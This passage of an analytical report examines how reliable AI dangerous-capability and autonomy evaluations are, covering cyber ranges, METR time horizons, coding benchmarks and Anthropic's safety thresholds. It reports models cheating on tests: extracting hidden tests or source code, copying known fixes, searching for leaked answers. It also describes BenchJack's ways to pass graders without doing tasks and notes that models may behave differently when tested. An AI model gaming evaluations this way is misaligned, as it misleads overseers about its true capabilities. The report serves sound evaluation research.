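AISI's next range, Zero Energy, removed one of these limits. It has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

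The models could not have looked up a solution to Zero Energy, since internet access was off and AISI had never used the range before. But a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the test is better evidence of skill at moving through a network than at getting into one. Again, no security team was responding to the attack. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking help in the public versions, so the result shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary user can get from them.

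### Flaws in real software

Shortcuts are an even less likely explanation when a model finds previously unknown flaws in real software, because nobody has published a solution and the software's makers can check whether a flaw is real. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited such flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026 and distinguished finding a flaw from building an exploit, which is a working method of attack that uses the flaw. For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The index has some of the weaknesses described above, because it includes the public Cybench scores and OpenAI results from runs in which models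 could browse the web. But much of Mythos Preview's lead came from other tests, including AISI's ranges, and Anthropic's experiments on real software supported the same conclusion.

The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations exceeded the 2025 level by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

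Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, allows a better comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Either the earlier tools were nearly as good at finding flaws, or there were few left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that it probably improved on earlier models more in judging which flaws were real and serious.

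Later tests, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compared two models on the same targets. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, set 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system that let it run its own commands on the server. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

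OpenAI reports more success. In expert-led assessments, Astra combined several previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer. "Hardened" may mean different things in the two reports, and the experts may have given the model better targets or more help than Irregular's automated challenges did. Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public set of known browser flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers, OpenAI built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

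Shortcuts therefore cannot explain the main finding that leading models can break into real software and simulated company networks. It is much less certain how well these models would do against defenders who notice an attack and respond. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, although Astra was far ahead on the real software.

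## Do autonomy tests show that models can do long tasks alone?

The best-known measure of how well models work without help is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes 50 percent of the time.

### How METR turns results into hours

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed, and relies on estimates where it has no usable times. In the first half of 2026, its test had about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

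METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the probability of success p to the length of the task t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

The fitting program chooses the values of h and β that best match the model's results. The time horizon is h, because p is 50 percent when t equals h. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

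p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Suppose a model succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts at one-hour tasks and two thirds of its attempts at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 and 2, so (h / 1)^β = 4 and (h / 4)^β = 2. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 4^β = 2, so β is 0.5. Then h^0.5 = 4, and h is 16. The model's time horizon at 50 percent reliability is therefore 16 hours, although the longest task it was given was four hours. Its horizon at 80 percent reliability is one hour.

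Real models show similar gaps. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of roughly one hour.

People often misread these figures. A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The figure also doesn't mean that a model can do half of what an experienced employee does in two days. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people who were timed on them were new to the material. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours.

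### From 11 hours to more than 270

In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

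METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

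The worked example shows how a scoring choice can change the horizon so much. Suppose the model also cheated in about 8 of every 100 attempts at four-hour tasks, and those attempts were scored as failures. Scoring them as successes raises its success rate on those tasks from 67 to 75 percent and its odds from 2 to 3. Now 4^β = 4/3, so β is about 0.21 and h is about 800 hours. A change of eight percentage points on four-hour tasks has multiplied the horizon by 50, because the curve is now so flat that it reaches 50 percent only at task lengths far beyond those tested.

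METR fits its curve to many more tasks, so a few results matter less than in this example. But none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, so 71 and 270 hours are both extrapolations. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

None of the three methods is clearly right. As on Cybench, counting cheating as success can overstate what the model can do, and counting it as failure can understate it. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several long tasks. If the model cheated mostly where it was stuck, this method also removes likely failures and pushes the estimate up. The standard figure of 11.3 hours is the safest of the three, but probably somewhat low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6.

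METR did not consider any of the autonomy test's figures a robust measurement, so it had to rely on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It concluded from these that the model was not far beyond its best competitors and could not fully automate AI research. The other benchmarks may have flaws of their own.

Even without cheating, the estimates for strong models depend on details of the method. In March 2026, METR found that removing the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. When METR instead counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though this change should only help a model. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve of success rate against task length, which moved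 the 50 percent point to longer tasks.

Task lengths are also uncertain. METR found that 80 percent of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. It still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction. A time horizon is therefore useful for showing that models have improved greatly over several years, but not for ranking two recent models with close estimates.

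### Can an agent pass coding tests without writing the code?

Much of the other evidence on autonomy comes from coding benchmarks, especially SWE-bench and its successors. In SWE-bench, an agent gets a real problem report from a public software project, along with the project's code, and submits a patch (a proposed change to the code). A program then runs the tests that came with the project's real fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that human reviewers screened.

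In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a system that searches for ways to pass such tests without doing the tasks. It directs a coding agent to study a benchmark, list its flaws and write a working exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task, and it found 219 flaws in all.

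The flaws fall into eight types. In some benchmarks, the agent and the grading program share an environment, so the agent can alter something the grader depends on. In others, the agent can reach the answers, or has more access to the computer than it needs. Some graders run code that the agent supplied or accept test results that the agent could have changed. SWE-bench had this last flaw, so a patch could make the tests appear to pass without fixing the problem. When a language model grades the work, text planted in an answer may change the grade. The remaining types are graders that check only for certain words, and scoring rules that an agent can satisfy without doing the task.

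Like a successful hypothesis-only baseline, BenchJack shows that a model could have gotten these scores by cheating, but not that any model did. To find out how a model got a particular score, someone has to read the transcripts, or close the loophole and rerun the test.

Some models took such shortcuts. IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fix from the project's stored history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61 percent.

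Models also look for leaked answers when there are none to find. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with the network blocked and all later versions of the code removed, so searching for the solution could not raise their scores. Nearly every model searched for it, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui defines searching broadly, to include listing the software installed on the computer, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons. But the searches were concentrated on the hardest problems, which matters for time horizons because the longest tasks most influence where the curve crosses 50 percent.

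### Repairing the benchmarks

OpenAI no longer uses SWE-bench Verified to measure its leading models. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the test stopped being useful for this because the best systems had saturated it and it was hard to rule out that models had seen its older problems in training. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI had also audited a sample of the tasks and found flawed tests in more than half of them.

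SWE-Bench Pro was meant to replace it, with 731 public tasks that often require changes to several files. It turned out to need extensive repairs as well. Dan and colleagues used AI agents to search for defects and had 23 engineers spend 404 hours checking what the agents found. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. The table groups these tasks by their main defect:

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect on scores |
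|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading program or test environment | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | – |

Of the 480 tasks, 403 had defects that could make correct work fail, and only 56 had defects that made a task too easy. A coding score can therefore understate a model's ability. In one task, the instructions led agents to report a program's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample".

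Copying raised scores instead. During the repairs, a leading model copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access to the site blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Copying had therefore hidden real ability on about two thirds of these tasks and a lack of it on the rest. In SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repaired version that also blocked such sites, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes.

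Dan and colleagues now block all network access except to the model itself, and grade each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. Under these rules, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating had made METR's results hard to interpret, solved 95.5 percent. The repairs may favor these two systems slightly, because one audit started from tasks they had failed. The models may also remember some of the published fixes. But looking up solutions during the test cannot explain the scores, and the leading models can clearly write code that passes demanding tests.

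### Would the projects accept the code?

Software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, want more from a patch than passing tests. In March 2026, METR reported on a study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers judged the patches as they would in normal work, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

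The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR used that figure as the human baseline and divided the models' approval rates by it, so a model with 34 percent approval would get an adjusted score of 50. On this scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

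This result lowered confidence in the scores, though less than it might seem. Some rejected patches had passed the tests even though they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of these faults. The models also had one attempt each, while a human programmer normally gets comments and revises the patch. The study is good evidence that passing the tests and being ready to use were different standards in 2025, but it predates the current models, so it doesn't show how large the gap is now.

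### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). The best models could already solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified, so METR and others had expected the tools to help.

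The trial reduced confidence that benchmark scores translated into useful work, but it did not test models working alone. The developers knew their projects well, whereas the people whose completion times METR uses to measure task length are new to the code. A model that matches a newcomer may be of little help to an expert, especially if the expert has to check its work. When METR had an agent do a small set of the trial's tasks by itself, the agent's code often passed the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

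A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 METR reported these results alongside the earlier one:

| | Change in time per task with AI | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting problems that would take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks its results probably understate the benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50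 an hour, which may have put some developers off.

The follow-up restored some of the confidence lost after the first trial. The developers' refusal to work without AI suggests that they found it useful, but doesn't show how much time it saved. METR had found in the first trial that developers' estimates of their own speed could be quite wrong.

### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

If models can do long technical jobs, the companies that build them should be making faster progress. METR staff looked for evidence of this during eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

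The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

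This is the strongest outside measure in the models' favor, but the published part is not fully independent of the scores it might support. Shortcuts that inflated every model's scores by the same amount would not affect the rate of improvement. But if newer models cheat more, or developers prepare them better for these tests, the index could rise faster without a matching gain in ability.

The unpublished evidence may not have this weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers move faster. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgment, which deserves some weight because METR took no payment from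 Anthropic and had previously published results unfavorable to AI tools.

Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers are less certain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that for overall progress to double, researchers must become much more than twice as productive. Computing power also contributes to progress, so if its growth hasn't changed, research on better methods must be going perhaps two to three times as fast. That research depends on both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of research grows with the square root of labor productivity, so labor has to become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

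Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The maintainers' reviews are a reason to question the assumption about quality, at least for the models of 2025.

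All these estimates concern people working with AI. They support the view that models do a large amount of useful technical work, but a company can speed up its research a great deal while its staff still choose the problems and catch the mistakes.

### Work that a program cannot grade

A program could score most of METR's tasks, and developers can train models on such work by rewarding correct results. Benchmarks built from these tasks will therefore tend to show models at their best, even if nobody cheats and every test is sound.

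In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some abilities had continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

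There were only two tasks, and METR's staff may be strict judges of evaluations, which are their specialty. But designing useful experiments is a large part of research, and a model that can't do it still needs someone to tell it what to work on. The evidence that models can complete long jobs alone is strong for coding jobs with precise instructions and results that a program can check, but much weaker for jobs in which the model has to decide what a good result would be.

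## How much should a test result change one's estimate of danger?

The worry with reading tests was overclaiming. People who believed the headlines of January 2018 expected too much of a machine, which probably did little harm. A dangerous capability test can likewise make a harmless model look capable, but it can also miss a real danger. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that in biology a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm. Bowman's warning about underclaiming therefore matters more for these tests than it did for reading tests.

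### What high and low scores are worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change an estimate. In this section, a model is "dangerous" if it has the capability in question. It "passes" if it scores above the score its developer treats as a warning, so a pass is a bad sign.

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(pass)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before a test, an evaluator gives a model a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and that 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones pass. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and 180 of these pass. Of the 800 harmless models, 80 pass. So 180 of the 260 models that pass are dangerous, or 69 percent. Of the 740 that fail, 20 are dangerous, or 2.7 percent.

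Now suppose shortcuts let half of the failing models pass. That adds 10 dangerous models and 360 harmless ones to the passes, so only 190 of the 630 passing models, or 30 percent, are dangerous. Among the remaining failures, 10 of 370 are dangerous, still 2.7 percent.

Poor elicitation has the opposite effect. If evaluators make too little effort to get a model's best performance, and half the models that could have passed fail as a result, 90 of the 130 that still pass are dangerous, which is again 69 percent. But 110 of the 870 that fail, or 13 percent, are dangerous too.

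| | Dangerous models that pass (of 200) | Harmless models that pass (of 800) | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound test | 180 | 80 | 69% | 2.7% |
| With shortcuts | 190 | 440 | 30% | 2.7% |
| With poor elicitation | 90 | 40 | 69% | 13% |
| With both | 100 | 400 | 20% | 20% |

In this example, shortcuts make high scores less alarming but leave low scores as reassuring as before. Poor elicitation makes low scores less reassuring but doesn't change how alarming high scores are. If a test has both faults, its result should not change the evaluator's estimate of danger, since half of each group passes.

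The WMDP paper and Ho and Berg both treat low scores as more informative than high ones. That is right if shortcuts are the main problem, but not if poor elicitation is. SecureBio considers scores typically lower bounds on ability, because they depend on the model's tools, any further training on the subject, and the information supplied with the question. A determined user with time and money may get more out of a model than a standard test does. SecureBio doesn't put a number on this effect, and the true figure could be well above or below the one half used here.

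### When the errors are not independent

The example assumes that, of the models that would otherwise fail the test, shortcuts let the same share pass whether the models are dangerous or harmless. It also assumes that poor elicitation causes the same share of otherwise passing models to fail in both groups. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

In a cyber test, a model may need hacking skill to get around the task, so shortcuts may help more of the dangerous models pass. If they help 90 percent of the dangerous models that would otherwise fail, and still half of the harmless ones that would, the chance that a passing model is dangerous barely changes, at 31 percent. The chance that a failing model is dangerous drops to 0.6 percent.

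Poor elicitation could affect dangerous models more than harmless ones. A model that can carry out a long attack may need good tools to show it, while a harmless model that passes by recalling facts needs none. Suppose poor elicitation causes half of the dangerous models that would have passed to fail, but doesn't change the results of harmless models. The chance of danger is then 53 percent after a pass and 13 percent after a fail, so both results become less informative. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, which could have a similar effect.

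Developers usually run several tests, and the errors in these may also be related. If so, further low scores may add no reassurance. A model that fails two sound, independent tests has only a 0.3 percent chance of being dangerous. But suppose half of all models fail both tests because the evaluators used the same inadequate tools each time. The chance of danger is then 12.6 percent after one failure and 12.2 percent after two. If the same half would fail any number of such tests, the chance is 15.6 percent after ten failures, because most harmless models in the other half will have passed at least one test by then.

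### From a probability to a decision

Whether to act on a probability depends on what each mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, meaning safeguards on a harmless model, and L the loss from leaving a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards work, they are worth having when the expected loss without them is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

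If acting needlessly is as bad as failing to act on a real danger, a developer should act when the estimated probability of danger is above 50 percent. By that standard, a high score justifies action if it comes from the sound test but not if it comes from the test with shortcuts, and poor elicitation doesn't change the decision. Someone deciding whether to believe a claim about machine reading is in roughly this position.

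If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or 4.8 percent. A high score is then enough reason to act, even on the test with shortcuts. A low score on the sound test clears the model, because it leaves a 2.7 percent chance of danger, but a low score on the poorly elicited test leaves a 13 percent chance and does not. For a low score to clear a model, poor elicitation could give low scores to no more than about one in 11 of the models that would otherwise score high. Poor elicitation is therefore a more important fault than shortcuts when missed dangers are much worse than false alarms.

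AI companies have mostly not said what probability of harm they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on how well they define this tolerance, and all got less than 25 percent. Many of their thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Even an outsider who knew a model's exact scores often couldn't predict what its developer would do.

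### Anthropic's biology decision of May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out levels of protection for the company's models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections. It acted anyway because, in aPassage Ho and Berg quote, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Under the policy, a model needs the higher level if it reaches the threshold or if Anthropic has not determined that it is far enough below. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below. In terms of the example, the policy requires action even at a low probability of danger, and only a convincing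 low score exempts a model.

The protections included programs that monitor users' requests and the model's answers and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It expected the blocking programs to need moderate extra computing power and sometimes to stop legitimate questions. It could remove the protections if later tests showed the model had not crossed the threshold. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had begun preparing before this model because it thought its upcoming models were increasingly likely to need the protections.

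Active Site's laboratory trial that summer found no clear effect on how many novices finished. Bayes' rule suggests that this result does not show the protections were a false alarm. Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double a novice's odds of finishing or to have no effect. The trial had a 64 percent chance of missing a doubling, and about a 95 percent chance of finding no effect if there was none. After a negative result, the chance of a doubling falls from 50 percent to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or 40 percent. If the possible effect were a tripling instead, its chance would fall from 50 to 22 percent.

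The actual result is somewhat stronger evidence than this, because slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it. But the trial is much better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one, and it included only novices. The decision still looks reasonable because its stated downsides were modest.

### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to greater acceleration.

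Anthropic announced the decision on November 10 in a filing for its sale of shares. It said it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said in a published document that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

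Observation alone had not settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, and METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. After reading METR's later assessment of progress up to October, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

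The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such measurements. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's best estimate for October was also about two, but that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. An estimate this close to the threshold cannot show which side of it the company is on.

The best argument for including expectations is that benchmark results reveal a faster trend only in finished models, after the research behind them has been done. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had happened before.

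Outsiders can't check a decision based on expectations. Zinner notes that METR could not publish some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and that the filing leaves out which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, and when. In Bayesian terms, the decision rested largely on the company's prior, which readers have to take on trust. A company that wanted to avoid a threshold could be just as vague about why it expected no acceleration.

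The policy calls for closer internal monitoring once the threshold is met. Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic checks of its models' behavior. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

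### Can a weak test justify costly measures?

The case for acting on imperfect tests depends on timing as well as on the unequal harm of the two mistakes. In an account of lessons from the laboratory trial by one of its leaders, METR notes that recent safeguards against weapons-related questions probably took teams of engineers months to build. A developer that waits for a trial to show the need may have no safeguards ready when the result arrives. Using safeguards early also gives developers time to find weaknesses and block fewer harmless questions. Waiting for the most conclusive evidence would mean waiting for an actual attack or a near miss.

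On the other hand, "we cannot rule it out" is easiest to say when the test is poor. In the example, the test with both faults leaves the estimate at 20 percent whatever the model scores, well above the 4.8 percent at which the developer should act. A developer following this rule would restrict every model and have little reason to improve its tests. False alarms would harm scientists and other users, who could not see the evidence for the restrictions if the tests were secret.

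Critics may also start with a lower estimate of danger. Ho and Berg found that existing biology tests do not fully address the main reasons for skepticism, namely that a weapon requires hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. Suppose a skeptic thinks for these reasons that a model has only a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. A high score on the sound test raises this to 8.3 percent, which is enough for action, but a high score on the test with shortcuts raises it only to 1.7 percent, which is not enough. Shortcuts therefore change the skeptic's decision, although they made no difference to the decision of someone who started at 20 percent.

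Much of this disagreement is about which measures a test should justify. Filtering weapons-related questions causes fairly little disruption and a developer can undo it, while pausing development is far more disruptive. If missing a danger would be only twice as bad as pausing unnecessarily, a pause makes sense when the probability of danger is above 33 percent. An evaluator who starts at 20 percent and sees a high score on the test with shortcuts ends up at 30 percent, which justifies the filter but not the pause, whereas a high score on the sound test would justify both.

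Weak tests can therefore support minor, reversible precautions, but rarely measures as disruptive as a pause. Developers should also be more cautious when a release is irreversible, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. METR considers a few months of extra risk tolerable for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, provided misuse is unlikely, because the developer can tighten the safeguards later.

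### Which checks change the numbers

Several of the checks that would improve dangerous capability tests come from research on reading.

| Check | What it improves | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-input runs | Find items that models can answer without the full question, so a high score means more | O'Brien and colleagues, on biology questions |
| Edited item pairs | Expose shortcuts that use the whole item | Gardner and colleagues, on reading; Balepur and Rudinger, on common sense |
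| Transcript audits | Find copied answers, and also correct work that a faulty test rejected | CAISI, AISI and METR |
| Private items | Prevent models from memorizing or looking up answers | AISI, in its simulated networks |
| Matched human baselines | Show what a score above the warning line means | SecureBio, with virologists answering in their own specialties |
| Trials with people | Measure what users achieve, not only what a model can answer | Active Site and Los Alamos National Laboratory |
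| Outside assessors | Check whether the developer tried hard enough and reported fairly | METR |

If transcript audits caught half of the shortcuts in the example, the chance of danger after a high score would rise from 30 to 42 percent, still well short of 69 percent. If better elicitation halved the number of models that wrongly fail, the chance of danger after a low score would fall from 13 to 8 percent, still too high to clear a model at the 4.8 percent threshold.

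Partial-input runs, edited pairs and private items target shortcuts, so they mainly make high scores more trustworthy. They do almost nothing about poor elicitation, which is the more serious fault when missing a danger would do great harm. Reading researchers had less need to worry about poor elicitation, because developers competing on a leaderboard were already trying to get the highest possible score. Ho and Berg point out that a company running a dangerous capability test may have an incentive to test too little or report too low a result, since a high score brings extra work and restrictions. Transcript audits help somewhat, because they can reveal that a model failed because it lacked a tool rather than the skill.

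Private items are also harder to check for faults. SecureBio notes that the most relevant tests closely follow a path to real harm, so their makers may have to keep them secret from outside scientists. Sharing them privately with auditors solves only part of this problem.

### What stronger evidence costs

SecureBio ranks evidence about biological risk in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of a model on a computer, laboratory trials with people, and actual incidents. SecureBio makes computer tests, so it has an interest in defending them, but it agrees that a well-designed trial would be more convincing. METR similarly suggests that trials may be "first among equals", but warns against basing a decision on them alone.

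The ranking depends on how well each study is done. In the earlier example, the negative trial reduced the estimated chance that AI doubles a novice's odds from 50 to 40 percent. A low score on the sound test described earlier would have reduced a 50 percent estimate of danger to 10 percent. The two estimates concern different claims, and real tests are probably worse than the invented one. Still, a trial that is too small can be weaker evidence than a good computer-based test. SecureBio warns that people may read a negative result from such a trial as "no risk" when the study could not have detected the risk.

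Trials are not always much more expensive than tests. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR thinks a shortage of people who can organize trials is a bigger obstacle than money. SecureBio, by contrast, describes a "cost cliff" between tests and trials.

Part of the disagreement is about which costs to count. The costs cited are mostly those of creating a study. Running an existing test on another model costs a fraction of that, while repeating a trial requires new participants and weeks of laboratory time. But models outgrow most tests within months, as METR points out, so developers have to keep paying for new ones. A trial could also include several models at once, although dividing the same participants among them would weaken each comparison.

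Larger trials would also cost more. In Active Site's trial, 6.6 percent of the internet group finished. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of those odds, a trial would need about 630 people by the standard formula for comparing two percentages, four times as many as took part. At the same average cost of about $12,400 per person, it would cost nearly $8 million. METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the true figure should be lower.

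Time is a greater problem. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Like Romero-Severson and colleagues, METR therefore proposes using occasional trials, perhaps two a year, to check the faster tests. SecureBio similarly suggests looking for test results that track how much a model helps people in the laboratory, as doctors use antibody levels to estimate whether a vaccine will protect someone.

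A positive trial result should also remain useful longer than a negative one. If a model clearly helps novices, a more capable successor probably will too unless safeguards prevent it, whereas a model that doesn't help may be followed by one that does.

### Assessors inside the companies

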